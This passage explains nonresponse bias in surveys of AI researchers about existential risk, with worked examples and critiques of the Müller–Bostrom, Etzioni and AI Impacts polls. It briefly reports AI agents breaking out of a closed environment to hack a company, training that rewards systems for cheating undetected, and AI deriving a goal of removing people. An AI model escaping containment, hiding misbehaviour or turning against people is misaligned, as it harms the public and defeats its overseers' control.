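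In the example, the team picks 50 of the 825 non-respondents. If all 50 answer and 11 are worried, the team estimates that 22% of non-respondents, or 181.5 people, are worried. Adding the 51 worried researchers who answered the first time gives 232.5 in 1,000, or 23.3%. The team doesn't need to know anyone's citation count or assume that people with similar careers think alike. But with 50 people in the follow-up, the margin of error is about plus or minus 9 points. Halving that margin would take a follow-up of about 170 people.

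Random selection matters because a team that follows up with whoever is easiest to reach only adds more willing people. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel point out in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* that without random selection, it is debatable whether the respondents still form a random sample. Large official surveys use the method to limit costs. According to NORC, a US survey organisation, the American Community Survey first contacts households by post and telephone, then selects a subsample of those that still have not answered.

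Following up with a sample of non-respondents fails if they don't answer either. In one early mail survey that Armstrong and Overton cite, the researcher selected 9% of the non-respondents and got answers from 95% of that group. A team emailing busy AI researchers is unlikely to get such a high response rate.

### Varying payments or invitations at random

A survey team can test for nonresponse bias by offering payment to a randomly chosen half of its list. The two halves hold the same opinions on average, so if the paid respondents answer differently from the unpaid ones, different sorts of people probably chose to respond in each half. Dutz and colleagues used this test and found substantial bias in their labour market survey.

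However, the test can miss a bias. If worried researchers are more likely to answer and payment doubles everyone's chance of answering, worried researchers will be equally overrepresented in the paid and unpaid halves, so the answers will match despite the bias.

The variation also has to affect the response rate. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) describes a survey that varied an advance postcard, the study's title, the position of the political questions and whether the enclosed payment was visible. These changes had no detectable effect on who responded (p = 0.418), so the analysts could not use them and instead used records of repeated contact attempts.

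Surveyors face a trade-off between getting the most answers and being able to run this test. When Grace and colleagues extended their $50 offer to everyone, they gained responses but gave up a comparison that could have covered the whole survey. Myers and Tham made the opposite choice. They acknowledge that sending every professor all the incentives and reminders would have brought in more answers, but doing so would have left no random variation to use for a correction.

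### Weighting the answers

Weighting corrects the published figures by counting some answers more than others. The simplest form, post-stratification, requires knowing the true size of each group in the population. In the example, the 40 highly cited respondents represent 100 people, so each counts as 100/40 = 2.5. The 135 other respondents represent 900 people, so each counts as 900/135 = 6.67. The weighted number of worried researchers is 24 × 2.5 + 27 × 6.67 = 240, or 24% of 1,000, which is the true share.

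The correction makes the result slightly less precise, because unequal weights make it more sensitive to the respondents with the largest weights. A standard measure of this effect, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 160 here, which means the 175 weighted answers are about as precise as 160 equally weighted ones.

When there are many traits, the groups may become too small, or the team may know the totals for each trait but not for their combinations. Raking solves this by adjusting the weights to one set of totals at a time. Suppose the team also knows that 700 of the 1,000 researchers work at universities and 300 at companies. Of its highly cited respondents, 30 are at universities and 10 at companies. Of its other respondents, 105 are at universities and 30 at companies. With the citation weights, these respondents represent 775 university researchers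 and 225 company researchers. The team multiplies the university weights by 700/775 and the company weights by 300/225. This changes the highly cited total from 100 to 101, so the team adjusts for citations again and repeats the cycle until both sets of totals match.

Inverse-propensity weighting weights each respondent by the inverse of their estimated probability of answering. Someone with a 40% chance counts as 1/0.40 = 2.5 people. The method's advantage is that a statistical model can estimate this probability from many traits at once. But a respondent with an estimated chance of 1% counts as 100 people, so a few unlikely respondents can dominate the result, and an error in the model can seriously distort it.

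All these methods assume that people with the same recorded traits have the same opinions on average whether or not they answer. Statisticians call nonresponse that meets this condition "ignorable" (Bailey, 2025, *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*). Random sampling within each group would make the assumption true (*Survey Statistics*, 2025, a statistics blog post), but among volunteers it can fail in two ways. An unrecorded trait may affect both opinion and response, as Bailey suggests social trust does in American political polls, or the opinion itself may affect response. For example, a researcher whose friends often discuss AI risk might be both more worried and more willing to answer, and worry alone might be enough to make someone open the email.

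### When worry itself drives response

Now let the same 1,000 researchers respond differently. Within each citation group, worried researchers are twice as likely to answer as the rest.

| Group | Worried who answer | Not worried who answer | Worried among respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited | 30 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 75% |
| Others | 45 of 180 | 90 of 720 | 33.3% |

The team again gets 40 answers from highly cited researchers and 135 from the others, so comparing respondents with non-respondents on citations gives the same result as before. The raw figure is now 75 out of 175, or 42.9%. Weighting by citations gives 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 33.3% = 37.5%, which is still 13.5 points above the true 24%. Weighting removes the 5.4 points that come from over-representing highly cited researchers, but not the rest, because the respondents in each group are more worried than their group as a whole.

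Weighting can even make the estimate less accurate. Suppose only 8% of the highly cited researchers respond, 6 worried and 2 unworried, and the others answer as before. The raw result is 51 worried out of 143, or 35.7%. This is too high because worried researchers are overrepresented among respondents, but the low response rate of the highly cited, a more worried group, offsets part of the error. Weighting the highly cited to their proper share removes that offset and raises the estimate to 37.5%, further from the truth.

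A follow-up survey of non-respondents still works if everyone contacted answers. In the example with 175 answers, 165 of the 825 non-respondents are worried, or 20%. If the team follows up 50 of them and finds 10 worried, it estimates that 75 + 165 = 240 of the 1,000 researchers are worried, which is the correct 24%. But if only 8 of the 10 worried researchers and 16 of the other 40 answer, a third of the answers come from worried researchers and the estimate rises to 35%. With about half of the sample answering, the follow-up in this case does little better than weighting.

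| Estimate | Worry doesn't affect response | Worried people twice as likely to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 29.1% | 42.9% |
| Weighted by citations | 24% | 37.5% |
| Follow-up of 50, all answer | 23.3% | 24% |
| Follow-up of 50, 24 answer | not calculated | 35% |
| True share | 24% | 24% |

Dutz and colleagues found this kind of leftover error in real data. After they corrected for observable characteristics, large differences remained between participants and non-participants in their survey. An analyst with only the survey answers could not have seen these differences.

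### Selection models

Selection models try to estimate the connection between opinion and response instead of assuming it away. The best-known type comes from a 1979 paper by the economist James Heckman and uses two equations:

willingness to answer = a + b × (payment and reminders) + c × (traits) + u

opinion = d + e × (traits) + v

A person answers the survey when their willingness is above zero. The terms u and v stand for all unrecorded influences on willingness and opinion, respectively. If the two terms are correlated, people who answer despite a low predicted willingness tend to have unusual opinions.

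The analyst first uses the whole list to predict each person's willingness to answer, z, from payments, reminders and traits. The analyst then calculates the inverse Mills ratio, λ = φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area to its left. This ratio is large for people who were unlikely to answer and close to zero for those almost certain to. Adding λ to the model of the answers gives a coefficient that estimates how strongly unrecorded willingness is related to opinion, and subtracting λ's contribution gives the corrected result.

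Myers and Tham did this for the professors, predicting response from the random incentives and reminders together with rank, university and field. The method assumes that the incentives and reminders are unrelated to the opinions under study, which random assignment makes plausible. It also relies heavily on the bell curve. λ is 2.44 at a 1.9% chance of answering and 2.11 at 4.5%, and it reaches zero only when everyone answers. The random variation therefore covers only a small part of λ's range. Differences in rank, university and field can extend that coverage, but the rest has to be extrapolated using the model.

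A simpler calculation shows how much such assumptions matter. In the earlier example, where worry drives response, suppose the team offers payment to a random half of the list. In the unpaid half, 88 of 500 people answer, and 38 of them (43%) are worried. In the paid half, 150 answer, and 50 (33%) are worried. The gap suggests that worried people are more willing to answer, but with so few answers, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

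To estimate the true share, the analyst has to make an assumption about the 350 people in the paid half who did not answer. Payment brought in 62 extra respondents, 12 of them worried. If the 350 are worried at the same rate as those 62, about 118 of the 500 are worried, or 23.5%, which is close to the truth. But the analyst could instead assume that payment multiplies everyone's odds of answering by the same factor, whatever their opinion. Under that assumption, the only estimate that fits the same counts is about 66 worried researchers out of 500, or 13%.

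Bailey's method assumes that payment, or any other random prompt, has the same effect on people with different opinions, and the second assumption is a version of this. It is wrong in the example, where payment multiplies the odds of answering by about 1.5 for worried researchers, many of whom would have answered anyway, and by 2.4 for the rest. Interest in the subject could plausibly cause the same difference in a real survey. Bailey warns that when the assumption fails, the correction can be worse than ordinary weighting.

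Bailey applied the method to a 2019 survey of American adults and estimated support for Donald Trump in the Midwest at 10 points above the conventionally weighted figure. Bailey recommends treating such a difference as a diagnosis, since it could come from real bias or from a prompt that worked better on some people than on others. Dutz and colleagues put existing methods through a more demanding test because they could compare the results with administrative records. The existing corrections they tried gave either wide ranges or estimates far from the truth. Their own model, which allows for two separate kinds of reluctance, came closer to the truth.

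### How a survey of philosophers examined its own selection

Expert surveys rarely include both a comparison of respondents with non-respondents and corrected results. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers published both for their 2020 survey of the profession, which asked about long-standing disputes such as whether free will exists. They invited 7,685 academic philosophers, sent two reminders and got 1,785 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 23%.

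Bourget and Chalmers had a database that covered almost all the philosophers they invited to their survey. It listed affiliations, and they inferred specialities from publications and gender from first names. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were 1.54 times as common among respondents as in the target population, while specialists in particular traditions, such as Asian or African philosophy, were about half as common and women were 0.77 times as common. Bourget and Chalmers weighted the answers by speciality and gender. They didn't also weight by region because it had little connection with most philosophical views and they had too few respondents to divide by all three variables.

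Correcting for nonresponse changed only nine answers on the 40 main questions by three percentage points or more. The largest change was in support for scientific realism, which fell from 68.5% to 64.7%. The share who accept or lean towards physicalism about the mind fell from 50.4% to 48.5%.

A second source of bias was that people could choose to answer extra questions. Everyone had to answer the 40 main questions and 10 chosen at random from 60 others, but 925 people went on to answer all 100. Because those 10 were assigned at random, Bourget and Chalmers could measure the bias by comparing the required answers with all the answers. For example, 58.5% of everyone who saw the question said true contradictions are impossible. Among those required to answer it, the figure was 54.2%, and weighting lowered it to 44.8%. This was the largest correction in the survey.

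The small changes elsewhere show that speciality and gender were not distorting most results, but they do not rule out substantial bias. Broad specialities can hide differences between the groups within them. In the philosophers' survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, against 17% of everyone else. If those specialists were unusually keen to respond, weights based on a few large clusters would not correct for it. Bourget and Chalmers think further biases are likely. They report the uncorrected percentages as their main results and give the corrected ones in separate tables.

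### A checklist for reading expert surveys

A check asks whether the people who answered resemble the people who did not. A correction changes the published figures. A team may find a difference and still publish raw results, or weight its results without having any evidence about non-respondents' opinions. These questions keep the two apart:

1. Who was on the list, what share of them answered, and how many answered the particular question?
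2. Could people tell from the invitation that the survey was about AI risk?
3. Check: did the team compare respondents with non-respondents, and do the traits it compared have much to do with opinions about AI risk?
4. Check: is there any evidence about the missing opinions themselves, from late answers, a random follow-up or randomly varied payments? If there was a follow-up, how many of the people selected answered it?
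5. Correction: are the quoted figures raw or adjusted, and for which traits?
6. How far did the adjustment move the result? A small change says little about bias from traits that the team did not record.
7. How much likelier to answer would people who hold the reported view have to be for the conclusion to fail?

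## What have the most-cited and most honoured researchers said?

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited living authors in AI how likely advanced machines were to cause an existential catastrophe. Twenty-nine replied, and their average answer was 8%. Three years after that survey, Oren Etzioni polled researchers whom their peers had elected to an honorary fellowship, and published the result as proof that experts saw no threat. Since 2023, many prominent researchers have also given their opinions by signing statements or talking to journalists.

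The AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, according to Müller and Bostrom. Of those who answered a question about an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs, about half thought the risk was negligible and most of the rest thought it was substantial.

### The poll of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom sent the same short questionnaire to four groups. The first was 100 of the most-cited living authors, drawn from a ranking by Microsoft Academic Search, a database of research papers. The second was the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The third group had attended a conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, and the fourth had attended a pair of conferences in Oxford on AGI. Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted all three conferences.

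For the question about risk, respondents had to assume that machines would one day be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
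| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% |

The most-cited authors gave a 13% chance to outcomes that were bad on balance and 8% to extremely bad ones, or 21% in total. Müller and Bostrom's summary gives a higher figure, about one in three, because it pools all 170 answers. People from the AGI conferences, the most worried group, received 20% of the invitations but supplied 42% of those answers. If each group counted in proportion to its invitations, the average for an extremely bad outcome would fall from 18% to about 12%. Even that average wouldn't represent the field, since nearly half of the invitations went to the Greek association.

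The poll also dates from a different period in AI. Respondents could tick any number of research approaches that might contribute most to human-level machines. Fewer than 40% ticked artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, while 48% ticked cognitive science.

Müller and Bostrom expected that people who thought such machines unlikely, or thought the idea confused, would be less inclined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused for that reason and told them that even writing such a questionnaire was "a waste of time". In their letter to the most-cited authors, Müller and Bostrom asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise misguided. But they also announced that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so recipients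 could easily guess what the poll was about. They conceded in the letter that the answers would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody replied.

Müller and Bostrom picked 17 non-respondents at random from the most-cited group and 11 from the Thessaloniki conference, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Two of the 17 and one of the 11 did, far too few to show what non-respondents in general thought.

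Müller and Bostrom's follow-up also compared only the dates by which people expected human-level machines, not their estimates of catastrophe, so it gives no evidence about non-respondents' views on danger. The two most-cited authors who eventually replied expected such machines sooner than the rest of their group did. Müller and Bostrom say they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected a later arrival, but add that the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

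### What 29 answers can settle

If the target population is the 100 most-cited authors, the 29 who answered, with an average of 8%, contribute 0.29 × 8, or 2.3 percentage points, to the average for the whole group. The average for all 100 would be 2.3% if the other 71 thought catastrophe impossible and 73.3% if they thought it certain. Both extremes are implausible, but much smaller differences also change the result. The average for all 100 would be 4% if the 71 averaged 2.4%, and 18% if they averaged 22%, which is slightly below the average for people at the AGI conferences.

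Even without nonresponse bias, the figure is sensitive to individual answers. It averages only 29 of them, so a single respondent who wrote 60% instead of 0% would raise it by about 2 points, which is the whole difference between the most-cited authors and the Greek association. The 16-point gap between the most-cited authors and the AGI conferences is harder to attribute to one or two people. It also fits a broader pattern in the poll, where both mainly technical groups gave much lower figures than both conference groups.

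### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected to Bostrom's use of such surveys and in 2016 offered his own poll as a correction. His respondents were Fellows of the AAAI, which elects them for significant contributions, usually sustained over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the association sent the anonymous poll to 193 Fellows that March, and 80 (41%) answered.

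The poll's only question was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?", with superintelligence defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". None of the 80 respondents chose the next 10 years. Six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that he had never asked the experts whether AI was a threat. They pointed out that Russell was one of the Fellows who answered "more than 25 years", and that he was worried all the same. They argued that by Etzioni's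 reasoning people should also ignore catastrophic risks from climate change, and suggested that the same data would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts think superintelligence inevitable.

They also argue that the two polls agree about timing. The most-cited authors in the earlier poll gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of machines that could do most jobs, a less demanding milestone than superintelligence. People with that view would naturally have answered "more than 25 years" when Etzioni asked about superintelligence in 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Bostrom worked and Dafoe was a research associate, notes that the two critics also published a more detailed comparison and found the results similar.

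Etzioni's published response was friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said all three of them agreed that claims about the risk should rest on data. He did not defend the weak point of his article, which is the inference that the danger is small because superintelligence is far off.

Dafoe and Russell's own evidence about danger is weaker than their criticism. They write that Bostrom did ask "people who should really know", and that more than half of the most-cited respondents gave at least a 15% chance to outcomes that were bad on balance or extremely bad. Of the 100 most-cited authors, 29 responded, so more than half means at least 15 people. If exactly 15 respondents held that view, the total among the 100 was between 15 and 86, depending on the views of the 71 who did not respond. Even if the 29 had been a random draw from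 the 100, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. If people who held the view were twice as likely to respond as the rest, about 35 of the 100 held it, and if they were half as likely, about 68 did. "On balance bad" also covers harms far short of extinction.

The Fellows' poll has the same gap, because 113 of the 193 Fellows did not answer. The share of all 193 who would have said "never" could be anywhere from 10% to 69%.

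### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted the signatures of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* noted that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had not signed either.

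Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often compared to a Nobel Prize for computer science, for their work on deep learning. They still disagree about how dangerous AI is, and all three restated their positions in the autumn of 2026.

Hinton is known for giving a numerical probability for AI risk. A Chinese article, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), traces his figure from about 10% in 2023, when he left Google to speak freely, to the 10–20% over the coming decades that he gave the *Guardian* in October 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had complained that the figure rested on neither science nor research. Hinton answered that he wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen, and that he wasn't making a prediction. He said that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

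Hinton had been just as frank about the number on the BBC a month earlier. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that he thought 10% within ten years was not unreasonable and 1% was silly, but said nobody knows how to produce a sound figure. A 10% chance within a decade is more alarming than 10–20% over several decades, so a collection of expert probabilities should list the two separately. Hinton's own account suggests treating either estimate as a measure of how seriously he takes the problem.

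Hinton's argument for worrying doesn't depend on the number. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his view that an AI system could come to want to get rid of people without any malicious person involved, because it derives that as a subgoal of its task. Hinton told the *Guardian* that humanity would get no second chance if AI did take over.

Bengio's recent warnings are about what AI systems can already do, and he gives no probability with them. 董, in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, summarises a September 2026 blog post in which Bengio wrote that AI systems have the hacking skills and persuasive ability to act against human interests in seriously harmful ways. He added that they can plan over days or weeks, and that companies' attempts to fix misbehaviour may be hiding it, because training can reward systems that cheat without being caught. In November he told an interviewer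 that "we're racing towards huge dangers" (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 박 (2026) reports the reasons he gave at an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026. LeCun said that present systems mostly reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software, and that they don't understand the physical world well enough. He expects gradual progress in many areas, so he doesn't think a superhuman system could suddenly appear and dominate everyone. He thinks developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

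Hinton and LeCun also disagree about whether better engineering will reliably contain more capable AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of the closed environment they were supposed to work in and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton cited this as something that people would have dismissed as fantasy a few years earlier. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do and that the closed environments were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable".

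Other prominent researchers have given warnings like Hinton's and Bengio's. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By 2015, the writer Scott Alexander had collected such views in a list of prestigious AI researchers. *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) quotes his criteria, which were a distinguished career and several strong statements about a near-term "singularity" or extreme risk from AI. The list refutes the then-common claim that no serious researcher is worried, but it cannot show what share of serious researchers are worried, because those who had said nothing were not eligible.

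### Company employees

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by company employees, warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Its signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement, so by 2026 senior figures at at least one more large laboratory had publicly expressed concern.

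The statement calls for tools to pace AI development but not for an immediate slowdown, which may be less than its most alarmed signatories want. Signatories who added comments had a range of concerns. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote about governance and whether the technology would serve the public interest. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could still sign because of concerns like Weidinger's.

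It is also hard to tell what share of eligible people the 1,171 signatories represent. They would be 23% of a hypothetical 5,000 eligible people, or 6% of 20,000. Finding the real share would require deciding whether to count lawyers and sales staff or only researchers. People who did not sign were not necessarily opponents, since some might support the statement but avoid signing anything in public. Having the chief executive's name on the list could also have encouraged people to sign, by making it feel safer or by making it feel expected.

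### What a list of signatures can prove

A signed statement records only agreement, so a missing name could mean that a researcher disagreed, was undecided or never heard of it. In a survey, people who reject a view can at least say so and be counted.

Suppose a list contains N researchers, a of them signed, and d have publicly rejected the statement's claim. The share who agree then lies between:

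a / N and 1 − d / N

If 30 of 100 researchers signed and two have openly disagreed, between 30% and 98% agree. More signatures raise the lower limit, but only open dissent lowers the upper one, and few people announce that they are not worried. The three Turing laureates of 2018 have all taken a public position. Hinton and Bengio signed in 2023 and LeCun openly rejects the premise, so exactly two of the three agree.

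The lower limit also assumes that signatories agreed with what they signed. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, which guards against forged names but not half-hearted agreement. *Why They're Worried* (2023) surveyed early signatories of another appeal from that year, the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Their reasons for signing varied widely, and not all of them agreed with every line or felt certain that AI posed an existential risk. The extinction statement is easier to interpret because it is one sentence about one risk. But it names no probability, timescale or remedy, so a person who puts the danger at 1% and a person who puts it at 50% could both sign in good faith. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says the aim was to open up discussion and make it widely known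 that a growing number of experts took such risks seriously, and a list of supporters serves that purpose well.

To get a useful minimum for support among highly cited researchers, an analyst would take a citation ranking that somebody else had compiled before the statement appeared, fix the cut-off, and only then look for the signatories' names. An analyst who saw the names first might choose whichever cut-off gave the most striking result. For example, the 2023 statement has the support of 100% of the two most-cited computer scientists, but that figure doesn't show how much support it has among those ranked lower.

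One suitable list is in *Voices of Innovation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which identifies 217 leading AI researchers in the United States. It draws on three top-100 lists for 2010 to 2021, ranked by number of papers, citations and h-index, so the 2023 statement could not have influenced who was on it. If 40 of the 217 had signed the statement, an analyst could say that at least 18% of that group endorsed it. The analyst would have to check for different people with the same name, and a list of researchers in the United States would probably leave out Bengio, who works in Montreal.

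Nobody appears to have published a sound count of this kind. Making one would take little more than an afternoon of careful matching, and would replace "many leading researchers" with a number. Doing the same with a statement by sceptics would provide the missing upper limit.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews can bring out reasons that signed statements and survey percentages don't convey. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people they describe as leading researchers, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The usual reason was that it would speed up every other danger, and 17 feared that development would move faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

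"Leading" covers a good deal here. The group included seven research scientists at frontier AI companies, four who had left such companies and three professors, but also five PhD students. Field and colleagues found people in three ways:

- Seven had written papers that turned up in searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion".
- Eight had links to relevant workshops at two major AI conferences.
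- Ten came through recommendations from earlier participants or through contacts from a training programme in AI safety.

Field and colleagues tried to include contrarians, and asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Even so, someone who has written about AI systems improving themselves is more likely than most researchers to think the subject important, whether as a danger or as a goal. Of the 182 people invited, only 25 (14%) took part. The 157 who didn't may hold different views, but the choice of whom to invite probably matters more, and the 80% figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus.

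The 20 also didn't all expect a runaway process. A researcher can rank a risk among the most serious and still think its extreme version improbable. In 16 of the 25 interviews, researchers expressed doubts about explosive growth, for example because computing power or good data might run short.

Participants at frontier companies said that they discussed these scenarios regularly and that their leaders encouraged it, while the academics were more sceptical. Some of that scepticism may reflect what academics feel able to say. One PhD student told the interviewers that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If that is common, a count of public statements will miss a larger share of worried academics than of worried company staff. Sceptics at the companies could feel pressure to keep their doubts private.

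## What do surveys of conference authors show, and could the missing answers change it?

AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016, and the 5% median that writers often quote comes from this series. But roughly 80% or more of the people invited have not answered, and their answers could change the result if their views differ from those of the people who did.

### Three surveys with the same median

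*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, of authors at NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at the same conferences, because its organisers shared their address list with another survey. The 2023 survey added four more venues and went to every author the organisers could reach.

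| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | NIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | six venues |
| People invited | 1,634 | about 4,300 | 18,459 |
| People who answered | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, mean | not reported | 14% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, median and mean | not asked | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% |
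| The same, from inability to control AI | not asked | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5%, 14.4% |
| Want more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, but the share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The mean answer to the extinction question hardly changed, although only 149 people answered it in 2022, so that year's mean has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

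The median can stay the same while opinion shifts, because people answer in round numbers. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 38% put it at 10% or more. About one in five therefore chose a figure of at least 5% but below 10%, and most of them presumably wrote 5%. The median is 5% as long as the middle respondent is among those who wrote 5%. An unchanged median is therefore weaker evidence of stable opinion than it looks, and equal medians are likewise weaker evidence that two groups of respondents agree.

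The figure also varies between surveys. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. The 524 who took part gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Katja Grace described the results as "coming soon" in its October 2025 *FAQ*, but none appear to have come out since. The latest figures in the series, from 2023, are three years old.

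### The invitations

In 2016, the organisers offered a reward for a 12-minute questionnaire and left its content and goals out of the invitation. In 2023, the questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes, and the organisers gave the topic in the email as "the future of AI progress". They also announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and offered $50.

The invitation still gave some clues about the subject. The 2023 emails named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to earlier surveys, which had received a lot of press, so a curious recipient could work out that the survey would include questions about catastrophe.

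Critics also object to the response rate. Grace and colleagues reply that 15% is normal for a survey of this kind, citing an analysis of 199 online surveys in which those sent to more than 20,000 people tended to get response rates of around 10%. This is a fair defence of how they ran the survey, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased. With 85% of the answers missing, the share of all invited authors who would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance could in principle be anywhere from 8.7% to 93.7%.

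### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues used academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar to look up 406 respondents (more than the 352 they count in the response rate) and a random sample of 399 nonrespondents.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% |
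| Average citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Average years since starting a PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 |

The regional differences could easily be due to chance, but the others probably are not. Grace and colleagues describe all the differences as small, which seems to understate the one in citations, where respondents had about 40% fewer than non-respondents. That gap is similar on a logarithmic scale, so a few very highly cited non-respondents can't explain it.

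The comparison is reassuring because citations and seniority did not predict when respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task. But this evidence is about timing, and we can't infer how dangerous someone thinks advanced AI will be from when they expect it to arrive. Grace and colleagues accept that traits they did not measure could still bias the results.

In 2023, the team again compared respondents with non-respondents, this time 369 and 589 people. The largest difference was in employment, with people working in industry 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person invited, and people in Asia 84% as likely.

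Women also answered less often than men. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues put women's response rate at 66% of the average. In the journal version, they wrote instead that women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which implies a response rate of about 70% of the average. The two versions lead to almost the same correction.

That correction is tiny. Women made up around one in ten of the people in the comparison. If they were 10% of non-respondents, they were 6.6% of respondents and 9.5% of everyone invited, so the survey underrepresents women by 2.9 percentage points. The resulting error is 2.9% of the gap between women's and men's opinions. If women were 20 points less likely than men to give extinction at least a 10% chance, weighting women to their share of everyone invited would lower the overall figure by 0.6 points.

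Even a very large gap between men's and women's answers would change the overall mean little. If every woman who took part had put the chance of extinction at 0%, the men's average would be 17.3%, and giving women their full weight would lower the overall mean from 16.2% to 15.7%. Women in the survey actually tended to put less probability on extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so the true effect is even smaller.

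People who studied in Asia matter more because there are many more of them. They were about 39% of the respondents whose region of study appears in the results on timing. If they responded at 84% of the average rate, their share should be about 46%. Their median on the extinction question was 10%, compared with 5% for people who studied in Europe or North America, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimated risk. Correcting for industry researchers' response rate would probably have a small effect, since company and university researchers both had a median of 5%.

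These comparisons make it unlikely that gender, region or type of employer distorts the headline figures much. But within a group such as men at European universities, the worried researchers may still have answered more often than the rest.

### Did people leave when they reached the questions on extinction?

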